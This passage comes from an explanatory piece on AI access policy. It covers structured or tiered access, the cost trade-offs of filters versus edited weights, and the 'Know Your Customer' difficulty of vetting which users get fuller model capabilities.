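Li and colleagues proposed structured access, which avoids this problem by checking the user instead of the question. They cited the precedent of OpenAI letting outside testers use versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both made this kind of access part of their products, Anthropic with Mythos for approved users and OpenAI with Daybreak Blue for cybersecurity.

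Offering different users different levels of access is cheaper with filters, because the owner needs only one set of weights. If the owner edits the weights instead, they must run two models, one of them for a small group that may use it too little to keep expensive machines busy. GRAM's removable modules come closer to the convenience of a filter.

Tiers also make the damage described above matter less. If virologists have the full model, the people who lose its help with introductory virology are mainly students and curious members of the public. That loss is real but smaller, so the owner can set stricter rules for everyone else.

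The difficulty then becomes deciding whom to approve, which Li and colleagues call the "Know Your Customer" challenge. A company can check a passport or an employer but not intentions, and an approved person may turn out to be dishonest or have their account stolen. Strict checks also favour people with a recognised employer. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the full model as much as a bank's security team does, but will find that need harder to prove.
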